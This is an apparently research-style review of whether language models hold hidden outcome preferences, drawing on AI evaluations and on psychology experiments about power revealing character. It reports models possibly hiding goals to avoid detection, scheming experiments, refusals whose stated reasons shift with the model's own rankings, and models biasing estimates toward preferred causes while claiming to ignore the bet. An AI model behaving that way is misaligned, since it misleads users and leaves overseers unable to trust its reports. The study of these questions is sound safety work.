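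The weak point in treating a quiet chat record as evidence is the premise that a model would not successfully hide its preferences. Anthropic concedes that a model might decide it must avoid being caught, and then do nothing noticeable for many months after release. A quiet record would not be good evidence about such a model. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, because it would have expected to see cruder failures first. It gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger than between earlier releases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called the argument weak for much the same reason. That criticism seems fair when the argument is extended to a much more capable model, but less fair for the older models, where the premise is more plausible.

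By August the record was no longer so quiet. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anyone who had been reassured by the quiet record had to make a similar adjustment. However, the rating covers more than the models' goals, because it also depends on whether a harmful attempt would succeed.

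The argument doesn't apply to a mild preference about malaria programmes. Anthropic was looking for goals dangerous enough to produce alarming behaviour, such as sabotaging safety research. A model that slightly preferred one charity to another could be used for years without doing anything alarming.

### When an agent does act

The likelihood ratio applies to actions as well as to silence. If an agent sends money to a malaria programme, that is evidence that it already had a goal only to the extent that the goal would make the payment more likely.

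The same payment can be very weak or strong evidence that an agent already had a goal, depending on the system prompt, as some invented percentages show. Suppose the prompt tells the agent that it is treasurer of a malaria charity. An agent that already had the goal might pay in 95% of runs, and one without it in 90%, because the job requires paying. With a prior of 20%, one payment raises the probability of a prior goal to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.72), or about 21%. If the prompt instead describes an ordinary bookkeeper and mentions no charity, the figures might be 50% and 5%, and one payment would raise the probability to about 71%.

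Experiments often give models strong instructions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts two experiments on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while seeming to cooperate. Meinke and colleagues often gave models a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and told them that nothing else mattered. Greenblatt and colleagues relied mainly on the models' default motivations, so Carlsmith regards their results as more direct evidence of a propensity to scheme (how likely a model is to do it, as opposed to whether it can). Apollo Research, which ran the tests that Meinke and colleagues described, accepts much of this. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* acknowledges that the tests mix capability and propensity, and that the two are hard to separate.

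Role-play has the same effect as an instruction. A model that takes a scenario for a thriller may act as the villain would, regardless of which outcomes it ranks highest when asked. Even dramatic actions can come from the assigned task. Claude models attacked real computer systems, for example, but Anthropic judged that they had stayed within the exercises they were given throughout. If researchers try 10,000 scenarios and report the most striking result, they will almost certainly see something that happens by chance only once in 2,000 runs.

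Comparing a model that ranked malaria first with one that ranked stray dogs first avoids several of these problems. If both get the same instructions and tools, a consistent difference in where they send the money would be hard to explain unless the models already differed.

### Whether anything could refute a hidden goal

A critic could say that this makes claims about hidden goals too easy to defend. If a quiet chat record is only weak evidence against a hidden goal because the model had no opportunity to act on it, it may seem that no observation could ever show that the goal is absent.

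But the excuse applies only where the model had no opportunity to act. Anyone who relies on it has to expect the preferences to show when the model can act, which makes the claim easier to refute than most claims about language models. In the example above, 1,000 agent trials with no sign of the preferences lowered the probability from 20% to less than one in 80,000.

"Refute" may also be the wrong standard. In ordinary logic, if a hypothesis implies that something will happen and it doesn't, the hypothesis is false. One of the two main claims in Sober's *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* is that this rule, modus tollens, has no counterpart for probabilities. A fair lottery makes it very improbable that any particular ticket will win, but when one does, nobody concludes that the lottery was rigged. The other claim is that evidence of this kind always compares hypotheses. An observation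 can favour one hypothesis over another if both give it a probability, but it can't count for or against a hypothesis taken alone. "The model has some hidden goal" gives no probability to any particular observation, so the critic would be right to complain about it. "The model will pay a malaria programme in at least one run in a hundred, given the tools and permission" does give one, and so does the rival claim that it will almost never pay.

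Suppose the trials show no sign of the goal, and someone argues that the model was hiding it. That might be true, but hiding was only one of the ways the model could have had the goal. Say that, of the original 20%, 18 percentage points were for a goal that would show in the trials and 2 were for a goal that the model would hide in them. The quiet record removes nearly all of the 18. It doesn't change the ratio of the 2 to the 80 for no goal, because a quiet record is equally likely in both cases. A hidden goal therefore remains possible, but the probability that the model has the goal falls to 2/82, or about 2.4%, which is roughly an eighth of what it was.

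The defender could avoid this loss if they had expected from the start that any goal would almost certainly stay hidden. But then a payment to a malaria programme during a test couldn't be evidence of a goal either, because a model that hides its goal in tests would be no more likely to make the payment than a model without one. To read action in a test as a revealed goal and silence as a hidden one, a person must have given each possibility a probability before the test.

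The critic is right about a goal that would never affect anything. No behaviour could count as evidence against it, and there is no practical reason to worry about it. A more serious possibility is a goal that stays hidden in every test but would guide the model when something real was at stake. Researchers can't safely wait to see whether the model would act on such a goal, so they need evidence other than its behaviour in tests it can recognise. Anthropic says that examining the internal workings of its recent models gave it some further reassurance, though it says it has done only a limited amount of this work.

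## People who gain power or opportunity

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges, in which a shepherd finds a ring that can make him invisible. He gets into the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon predicts that a just man and an unjust man would both take whatever they liked if they had such rings, because people behave justly only for fear of the consequences. If he is right, an honest record is weak evidence of an honest character in anyone who never had such a ring. In the same way, chats that reveal no preferences about outcomes would be weak evidence that a model lacks them if it has never had tools.

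Psychologists have tried less dramatic versions of this by giving people power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) defines power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others who can't do the same in return. One hypothesis is that power reveals character. *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (Nautilus, 2017) takes this view and quotes Michelle Obama's remark that being president doesn't change who you are but reveals it. The other hypothesis is that power changes character, as in Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. These hypotheses correspond roughly to the revealing and creating accounts of models.

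### Measuring the person first

Watching people who already hold office can't settle the matter. If officials steal more than other people do, the job may have corrupted them, it may have let them do what they always wanted to do, or thieves may have been keener to apply. Random assignment removes the last possibility. Researchers first measure a disposition, often weeks ahead and among unrelated questions so that nobody connects it with what follows. They then give power to some of the participants at random and observe how everyone behaves. The results fit an equation of this form:

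Y = a + b·D + c·P + d·(D × P)

Y is the behaviour, D is 1 for people with the disposition and 0 for others, and P is 1 for people with power and 0 for others. People with and without the disposition differ by b when they lack power and by b + d when they have it. If power reveals character, d should be large, because people who behaved alike before will now behave differently. If power changes everyone's behaviour in the same way, c should be large and d close to zero.

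An experiment by Guinote, Weick and Cai (2012), in *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?*, shows how this works. They used a questionnaire to sort people into pro-social and pro-self types, and 86 of them came back a week later. Some learned that their opinion would carry 60% of the weight in a decision about a university course-credit scheme, and others that it would carry none. Then, in what looked like a separate study, each participant had five tokens, each worth 10 points if kept and 20 points to a partner if given away. Among those who had done a neutral word exercise beforehand, the average numbers of tokens given away were:

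| | No power | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-self | 2.62 | 1.36 |
| Pro-social | 2.42 | 3.67 |

If D is 1 for pro-social people, then a is 2.62, b is −0.20, c is −1.26 and d is 2.51. Pro-social people gave away 2.31 more tokens than the others when they had power, but were no more generous when they didn't. Someone who had observed only the people without power would have concluded that the questionnaire didn't predict generosity.

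Even so, a large d doesn't prove that power reveals character, because power might change different people in different ways. Power could also reveal character when d is zero. Glaucon expects the just man and the unjust man to behave identically once they have rings, so he predicts a large c and a d of zero, yet he thinks the rings only reveal what both men wanted. The design can detect a revealed disposition only if people differ in it. Better evidence that power changes people would be that their dispositions were measurably different after they lost it, but most of these experiments ended too soon to check.

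### Dispositions that showed under power

People with a communal orientation give according to what others need, while people with an exchange orientation expect something comparable in return. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, predicted that power would make communal people think of their responsibilities and exchange-oriented people think of their own interests. They brought power to mind with words in one study and with ordinary surroundings, such as the seat behind a professor's desk, in two others. Communal people then acted in more socially responsible ways and exchange-oriented people in more self-serving ones. This difference did not appear without the cue.

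*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by DeCelles and colleagues, found something similar for moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's idea of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with less self-interested behaviour in people with a strong moral identity and more in people with a weak one. The survey couldn't rule out self-selection, but the experiment gave the same result. The proposed mechanism complicates the view that power is revealing, though, because power seems to have changed what people noticed as well as what they felt free to do. It made people with a strong moral identity more aware of moral issues and people with a weak one less aware.

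If power reveals people by freeing them from outside pressure, powerful people should be less swayed by it. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues tested this in five experiments in *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (2008). In one, people did a dull sentence-making task, then rated it after seeing fake ratings from earlier participants that averaged 9.75. People who had just written about having power over someone rated the task 8.68 on average, while those who had written about lacking power rated it 9.55. People who saw no fake ratings, and so presumably gave their real opinion, rated it 8.56. Power seems to have let people state an opinion they already had, but this experiment had only 42 participants in four groups.

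Another experiment comes closer to the full design. Galinsky and colleagues classified 72 students as pro-self or pro-social (12 fitted neither) and gave some of them power. They then told the students that the opponent they were about to negotiate with was either tough or cooperative. Everyone noticed the opponent's reputation. Among students without power, that reputation predicted how much they wanted to build a relationship with the opponent, while their own social values did not. Among students with power, their social values predicted this and the opponent's reputation did not.

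This supports the revealing view less strongly than it appears to, because Galinsky and colleagues analysed the two groups separately. An effect that is significant in one group and not in the other may still not differ reliably between them. The coefficient for social values was 0.46 (standard error 0.58) without power and −0.82 (standard error 0.32) with it. The difference is 1.28, with a standard error of √(0.58² + 0.32²), or about 0.66. That gives a ratio of 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The same calculation for the opponent's reputation gives 2.4. So the experiment is better evidence that power weakens outside pressure than that it strengthens a person's own values.

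Guinote and colleagues argued that powerful people rely more on whatever comes to mind easily. This is usually something habitual, but the situation can bring something else to mind, so they doubted that power strengthens dispositions as such. Their second experiment resembles the case of the bookkeeping agent with money left over. Participants listed all the charities they could think of, and two weeks later learned that they would act as either a manager or a subordinate. While the participants waited, the researchers told them that the project had spare money and asked each of them to choose three charities to receive it.

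When the screen was blank, managers chose charities that had come to mind early in the first session (average rank 2.82), while subordinates chose ones that had come to mind later (5.45). When the screen listed 13 well-known charities, the averages were 6.72 for managers and 5.59 for subordinates, and the difference was not significant. The list removed the managers' apparent attachment to their own favourites. In the token experiment, power also made no difference after people unscrambled sentences containing words that went against their disposition. Pro-social people, for example, were given words about competition.

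The exact numbers are unreliable. With N people split evenly into four groups, the standard error of an interaction is 4σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the behaviour within a group. That is twice the standard error of a simple comparison between people with and without power, so detecting an interaction of a given size takes four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of that size. The charity experiment had 30 participants, which gives a standard error of about 0.73σ, so only an interaction of at least about 1.5σ could have reached significance. Real effects that large are rare in social psychology, so a significant result from a study this small is probably an overestimate.

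### Power that pushes everyone the same way

The best-known theory of how power changes people is the approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in 2003. According to the theory, powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel more positive emotion, think more automatically and act with less restraint because they have more rewards within reach and fewer people to fear. People without power pay more attention to threats and hold back. These effects should occur whatever people were like beforehand. But we would also expect people to act with less restraint if their existing desires had become easier to satisfy, so evidence for the theory isn't necessarily evidence against the revealing view.

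Bendahan and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on change, because they gave people real power over real money. In their first study, at a Swiss business school, they randomly chose 162 of the 478 participants to be leaders. Each leader divided points between themselves and either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader got slightly more than each follower. A leader could instead give up 10 points to make the shares equal, or gain 50 points while the followers lost a total of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, gaining 150 points while the followers lost 180.

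Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% probability of choosing an antisocial option. The probability was 61% with three followers, 59% with four options, and 78% with both.

In the second study, participants first said what a responsible leader ought to do. Only 3.33% chose the antisocial option, and the researchers told everyone this result. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. All began with one follower. The researchers randomly selected 72 leaders to gain two more followers in the second stage and a very antisocial option in the third. These leaders' estimated probability of acting antisocially in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

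People's answers beforehand looked sincere but were a poor guide to what they did once acting on them cost money. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the antisocial option, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the second and third stages, compared with only 19% of those with high power. The question was about what a leader should do rather than what the person wanted, so this isn't quite a case of people failing to act on a preference.

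Honesty is the most important measurement for testing the view that power reveals existing dispositions. Participants had completed a personality questionnaire weeks earlier, and the more honest ones made fewer antisocial choices at the start. But power raised honest leaders' antisocial choices about as much as everyone else's. The increase was steepest in leaders with high testosterone. That looks more like power revealing a disposition, although those leaders may simply have been easier to change.

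Bendahan and colleagues explain the effect with a small model of what a leader gains from a decision:

U = L + l·x − θ(p) × max(x − n, 0)

L is what the leader starts with, x is how far the leader shifts the split in their own favour, and l is the gain from each unit of x. n is the largest shift that other people would accept. Each unit beyond n carries a psychological burden, θ(p), which falls as the leader's power, p, rises. As an invented example, suppose l is 5 and θ is 6 for a weak leader and 4 for a powerful one. The weak leader stops at n because the burden of each further unit is greater than the gain. The powerful leader still benefits from each further unit, and so takes as much as the rules allow.

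In this model, a leading account of how power corrupts, the leader's desire for money never changes. Power only reduces the discomfort at cheating others that had held the desire back. The discomfort masked the desire, as packing masks a glass's fragility. One could reply that this discomfort is part of a person's character, in which case power does change the person.

The payoffs may also explain the result without any change in the leaders themselves. When a leader in the second study had one follower, the antisocial choice took 60 points from that follower. With three followers, it took 20 from each. The total loss was the same, but some leaders may have minded less when nobody lost very much. The fourth option tripled the extra money on offer, so some leaders may have turned down the small gain but accepted the larger one. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does Power Corrupt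 the Mind?*, varied the same two things. More followers reduced leaders' principled moral reasoning, while more payout options let leaders behave more selfishly. The effect of having more followers is evidence that leaders changed, but the effect of having more options could be due to opportunity alone.

Research led by Nicole Mead gives more direct evidence that power changes people. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, she and her colleagues made about half of 206 people the "boss" and then measured narcissism. Power raised the part of narcissism that concerns entitlement and exploiting others, but mainly in people who wanted power most. A researcher who looked only at behaviour would find a large d and might wrongly conclude that power had revealed a fixed trait, when it had changed the trait.

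### Permission and cues

The personality psychologist Walter Mischel distinguished strong situations, in which nearly everyone does the same thing, from weak ones, in which people follow their own inclinations. A free afternoon may therefore reveal more about someone's personality than a fire drill does. Power tends to put people in weak situations because it removes constraints.

But a person also needs something to respond to. Under trait activation theory, which Tett and Burnett set out in 2003, a trait shows only when the situation contains a cue relevant to it. A generous person with a free afternoon won't do anything generous if nobody needs help. Judge and Zapata's 2015 meta-analysis of personality at work supports both ideas. Traits predicted performance better in jobs where people could decide how to do the work, and particular traits were better predictors in jobs that called for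 them, such as extraversion in jobs that required social skills.

This may explain some of the conflicting results on power. A manager choosing charities on a blank screen has freedom, a relevant task and nothing to suggest a particular answer, whereas a list supplies 13 answers. The fourth option in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments gave leaders more freedom, but it also offered them all a large sum of money, which may have made the situation stronger in the relevant sense. If so, it is less surprising that honesty did not interact with power.

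### Who ends up with the opportunity

Outside the laboratory, people partly choose their own opportunities. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang asked students in India to roll a die in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but some reported totals too high to be plausible. Students who reported higher totals were more likely to want a government job. Among government nurses, cheating on the same task predicted fraudulent absence from work, so the task seems to measure something relevant to conduct in office.

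An official may therefore have been dishonest before taking the job, and that dishonesty may have helped lead them to it. But Barfort and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Denmark, where corruption is rare and the more honest students favoured public service. People seem to choose a job partly for what they expect it to let them do.

Until late 2002, diplomats in New York could ignore parking fines because of their immunity, much as Glaucon's ring lets its wearer escape punishment. In a 2007 paper, Fisman and Miguel compared the unpaid tickets of diplomats from different countries, who all faced the same lack of enforcement. Diplomats from countries ranked as more corrupt had more unpaid tickets. When the city gained the power to confiscate diplomatic number plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. These results partly support both hypotheses, since the same freedom brought out differences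 that existed before the posting, and nearly all the bad behaviour stopped once the city could punish it. However, the study measured disposition by country rather than by individual diplomat.

Research on crime can help distinguish a standing goal from one that an opportunity creates. Thieves determined to steal a vehicle should switch to another kind when one becomes harder to steal. In 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, which made it harder to steal them on impulse because few thieves carry a helmet. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott reported in 1989 that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell.

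Most of the missing motorcycle thefts, then, did not turn into thefts of something else. Many of the thieves probably hadn't set out to steal a vehicle, but were ready to take a motorcycle if it was easy to ride away. This is the difference between having a goal and being disposed to form one. Researchers could test for a goal without questionnaires by blocking one route to an outcome and seeing whether the person finds another.

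### What has held up

Since Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh's experiments, social psychologists have lost much of their confidence in priming, the technique of changing behaviour with subtle cues. In the best-known example, also from Bargh, people who had read words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that the evidence available by 2012 was compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to a very large one, and that later preregistered studies, with analyses fixed in advance, largely failed to find the effect.

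One of that article's criticisms applies directly to research on power and character. When a study failed to reproduce the original effect, psychologists often published it as the discovery of a moderator, meaning a condition or kind of person for which the effect did appear. The claim that power makes communal people kinder and exchange-oriented people more selfish involves a moderator. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh predicted theirs, which makes a chance result less likely, but researchers across the literature had many traits to try.

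Direct replications of power studies have had mixed results at best. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated an experiment that compared power over other people with freedom from other people's influence, using 295 participants where the original had 113. The effects on stereotyping partly replicated, but the effects on the tendency to act did not. FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications, lists a failed replication of *From Power to Inaction*, which tested whether power affects people differently when they feel torn about something. Feeling torn had an effect, but the expected interaction with power did not appear. In another failed replication listed by FORRT, of *Culture and concepts of power*, people's measured cultural orientation did not predict how vividly they remembered power as something to use for others. None of these replications repeated the four studies usually cited for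 the revealing view, but two of them tested the same general kind of claim, that the effects of power depend on what is going on inside the person.

The evidence for the average effects of power is stronger. In *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples with 269,534 participants and concluded that the evidence supports Keltner's theory well. Power was more strongly linked to approach than to reduced inhibition, and it affected behaviour mostly through people's feelings. However, combining biased studies doesn't remove their bias, and meta-analyses also favoured priming before the large replications failed.

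In a second meta-analysis, *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2025) separated the power people hold from the power they feel they have. Across 245 samples, feeling powerful explained behaviour better than holding power did. Holding power made people bolder to the extent that it made them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more inhibited, perhaps because people in real positions have more to lose. Many laboratory studies created only the feeling of power, so they may exaggerate how much a real promotion makes people bolder.

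Power also does not always make people more selfish. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that power did more than status to encourage helpful acts that did nothing for the helper's own standing.

The most trustworthy finding is probably that people with more discretion over real money take more of it, on average, even when they have just heard that almost everyone disapproves. It is plausible that power also brings out differences between people, and several research groups have found this with different traits. But the experiments that best support this claim are small, the interactions they found between power and traits are often barely significant, and Bendahan and colleagues' larger study found no such interaction for honesty. Guinote and colleagues' narrower claim, that powerful people act on their dispositions unless the situation suggests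 something else, fits more of the evidence, though it rests on samples of 64, 30 and 86.

### A history and a prompt

The comparison with language models breaks down because people have more continuity between roles. A person promoted to manager keeps their memories, habits, friends and reputation, and most of these outlast the promotion, so it makes sense to measure someone's values one week and look for them the next. A model's operator can give it a new role with a few lines in the system prompt. For people, the nearest equivalent may be the list of charities or the sentences about competition, and even those were enough to hide a disposition. A full job description is a much stronger intervention, so a change in behaviour that would be startling in a colleague may be unremarkable in a model.

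Models make better subjects in another respect, because they can be tested without any memory of earlier sessions. Psychologists have to wait a week or two between sessions and mix their questions with irrelevant ones, so that participants won't guess the purpose and try to be consistent. An experimenter can give the same person more power partway through, as Bendahan and colleagues did, but the person remembers the earlier rounds. Researchers who have applied the design to models can measure a ranking in one session, then run fresh copies with and without the opportunity to act.

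## Offering models the outcomes they say they prefer

A fundraiser who loves pandas will probably work harder on a panda appeal than on a cockroach appeal, even at the same wage. If a model's ranking of outcomes affects its effort in a similar way, it should do better work when good work would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Two groups of researchers tested this in 2026, both measuring the rankings beforehand, as the psychologists had done with people's values.

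### Advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied five leading models from two developers in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They identified the models only as A to E. They asked each model to choose between every possible pair of 72 entities to which a user might give money, and repeated each of the 2,556 comparisons five times. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The models could also sort the names alphabetically almost without error, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to their preferred order.

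A simulated user then said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked the model which of two entities should get it. The models were never told to act on their preferences, but their advice closely followed the ranking. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98 for this choice, and between 0.80 and 0.91 when the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities.

A model that wanted to help its favourites could hardly do more in a chat than recommend them to a donor, but a model that wanted nothing might give the same advice. The ranking came from asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and a user deciding where to donate is asking nearly the same thing. An honest model that thinks a charity does a lot of good will therefore favour it in both answers, whether or not it wants the charity to have the money. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) makes the related argument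 that experiments on pleasure-like states in models fail to separate those states from value judgements.

The refusals are harder to explain as honest advice. For the results above, the researchers had started each model's reply with words agreeing to answer. Without those words, the models often declined to choose, and the software repeated the question up to 100 times. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they had ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. In three of the models, the reasons they gave also changed. These models called the decision a personal one for the user in 96% to 99% of refusals about the top quarter of entities, but in only 51% to 61% of refusals about the bottom quarter, where they claimed neutrality much more often. A user who got such a refusal would not know that the model might have answered if asked about a different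 charity.

Even so, this may be caution learned in training. If an organisation is controversial, a model may both rank it low and avoid discussing it, without the ranking causing the avoidance.

### Working for a favourite

Slama and colleagues then tested whether models did better work for entities they preferred. The user now claimed to be in an online competition, with a $1,000 prize that would go to a named entity if the model got the last question right. The researchers ran the test with all 72 entities, using 9,427 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about short passages.

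Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they ranked higher (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64). Models A and E showed no reliable relationship. Model D tended to be less accurate when the money would go to an entity it ranked higher. Its correlation of −0.24 just missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but a second set of 3,270 questions gave −0.29, which passed. The researchers had also decided beforehand that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

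These correlations make the effect look larger than it was, because they measure how consistently accuracy rises along the ranking, not how much. Model C got 88.9% of questions right for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions in 9,427.

Model D's results make it harder to attribute differences this small to motivation. It refused to answer BoolQ questions more often for entities it ranked higher, while model C refused more often for those it ranked lower. It seems more likely that the names affected model D's answers for some reason unrelated to motivation than that it was working against the entities it prefers. If so, the same could be true of models B and C.

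To test agentic work, the researchers gave the models web search and tools for running code. They used 53 of the easiest tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 hacking puzzles from Cybench. They told the models in the prompt that a competition's organisers would donate up to $1,000 to an entity, depending on the share of tasks solved. To save compute, they used only each model's five most preferred and five least preferred entities. They ran each task five times per entity, for a total of 2,650 GAIA runs and 800 Cybench runs per model. No model did significantly better on either benchmark when the donation would go to the entities it preferred most rather than those it preferred least.

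How large an effect could they have missed? With n independent runs on each side and a success rate of p, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

δ = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of passing it. GAIA had 1,325 runs on each side. If the models solved 70% of the tasks, δ is 2.8 × √(0.42/1,325), or about 5 percentage points. Cybench had 400 runs on each side, so δ is about 8 points at a success rate of 80% and 10 points at 50%. These comparisons could easily have missed a real gap of three points on GAIA or six on Cybench. Like the rule of three, the formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task may not be.

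To detect a gap as small as model C's on BoolQ, the researchers would have needed about 91,000 GAIA runs on each side. The agentic results therefore make a large effect unlikely, but they don't show that preferences affect a model less when it acts as an agent than when it answers reading questions. Slama and colleagues compared the two directly and found no reliable difference.

### A prize for someone else

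Models may also already be doing their best on tests with right answers. Zhou and Ackerman first tried a strongly worded appeal for effort on standard science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, and it didn't raise scores. A prize was unlikely to do so either, so they chose tasks on which the appeal did help: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

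Seven models took part, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each had ranked political policies, and had also ranked outcomes in which different numbers of lives were saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The prompt then described a writing competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. For GPT-5.4 mini, this could mean saving 60 human lives in one version and one king cobra in the other. Three other models compared the two entries in both orders without seeing the prizes, and the majority decided the winner.

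The researchers used the same method to compare other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | Share won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

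Offering preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas appeals for effort improved it in 25. The percentages leave out ties, which made up 54% of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes. Counting each tie as half a win for each side would shrink the advantage of the preferred outcomes from 1.2 percentage points to about half a point.

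A result near 50% would be hard to interpret without the other three comparisons, because the judges might have been unable to tell good writing from bad, or the models might have had no room to improve. The appeals for effort count against both explanations, since they made essays about 17 words longer on average, with rarer words and deeper arguments, and the judges noticed. The method can also detect a much subtler influence, at least in essays, where the "world-class" version beat the "skilled" one 74.4% of the time.

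The models were taking in the sentence about the sponsor, and it could affect their writing. They wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. These harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt as the attractive ones.

These controls don't show that the prospect of a good outcome can make a model work harder. Developers train models to follow instructions and to avoid helping with harmful projects, so an appeal for effort or a harmful cause may trigger a trained response. Zhou and Ackerman had no example of a reward that improved the writing, so it's unclear whether these models lacked motivation for the particular outcomes on offer or don't respond to rewards of this kind at all. Either answer would count against the idea that the rankings work like human desires.

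### Objections to the null result

One objection is that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman has replied that harmful causes changed the writing in the same setting, and that when the models reasoned in writing, they took the offer at face value much more often than they questioned it. The first point is weaker, because a model might avoid helping a harmful cause even if it doubted that the sponsor existed. The second covers only doubts that the models wrote down.

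Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable tendency for the preferred side to win more often as the gap in utility grew. This counts against the explanation that the prizes were too small or too close together in the ranking. The preferred side did win 57.3% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps. Ackerman traced this to the political policies, where the models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked very low and no better for those they ranked high. As with the refusals in Slama and colleagues' experiment, the models seem to hold back from outcomes they rank low, which may be the same trained reluctance that harmful causes trigger.

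A reader of the work asked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. They weren't, since appeals for effort beat a baseline prompt, while offers of preferred outcomes did not (they won 48.6% of the time against it). The reader also suggested that training might have broken the link between preference and quality. Developers reward good answers whatever the subject, so a model could learn to write equally well for any cause and improve only when told to. Showing that the models could write better doesn't rule out this explanation. Testing models before they receive this training might, although Ackerman sees no particular reason to expect those models to be better at acting on their preferences.

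Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum because they wanted to measure automatic responses. That suits a study of learned associations, which they think is probably what they found, but it's less suited to detecting a goal, because a model may need to reason to connect a preferred outcome with a plan for getting it. Zhou and Ackerman allowed reasoning on the essay task, and the preferred outcomes still made no difference. Neither group settled what happens in the most capable models. Zhou and Ackerman left out the newest ones because of cost, and the models both groups tested are now well behind the best.

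### Why advice showed more than agentic work

Slama and colleagues found obvious preferences in the models' advice, which any chat model can give, but could not detect them when the models had a browser and could run code. This is close to the reverse of what the revealing account predicts.

The ranking-only account easily explains this if giving advice is just another way of stating the ranking. Defenders of the revealing account could say that training for helpfulness hides the preference whenever the model has a task. Slama and colleagues consider this possible, and suggest that complex tasks might strengthen the effect. If training does hide preferences, they should have more influence in models with less of this training, or when it is unclear what would help the user.

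But the agentic tasks also gave the models less freedom than the advice did. A user asking where to donate lets the model choose the recipient. In the GAIA and Cybench runs, the recipient was fixed and the tools were useful only for solving the problem, so a model could favour one entity over another only by doing the user's work better or worse than usual. By contrast, the bookkeeping agent with money left over can send it to malaria programmes without doing its accounts any worse. These experiments therefore test whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer, and a model that never does might still bring those outcomes about when it has discretion.

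### Choosing, steering and persisting

Preferences seem to influence which work models choose more than how well they do it. Wang and colleagues found that models chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found that five older models tended to choose the tasks they had said, in separate sessions, they were more motivated to do. Promising $1,000 for success made a model more likely to choose a task, but such encouragement had uneven effects on the quality of the work.

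Nahum and colleagues also found that models did better on tasks they reported being motivated to do, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. This does not necessarily contradict Zhou and Ackerman, because Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks. Ackerman points out that a model's reported enthusiasm for a task may partly be a prediction of how well it will do. Nahum and colleagues' data fit that reading, since reported motivation had a correlation of 0.80 with a measure combining mastery of a task and lack of fear of it. Zhou and Ackerman avoided the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

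*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that promised outcomes can affect a model's work. It asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the other way round. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when there was no bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should have favored the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude models often kept revising their assumptions until the total crossed the threshold, while insisting that they were ignoring the bet.

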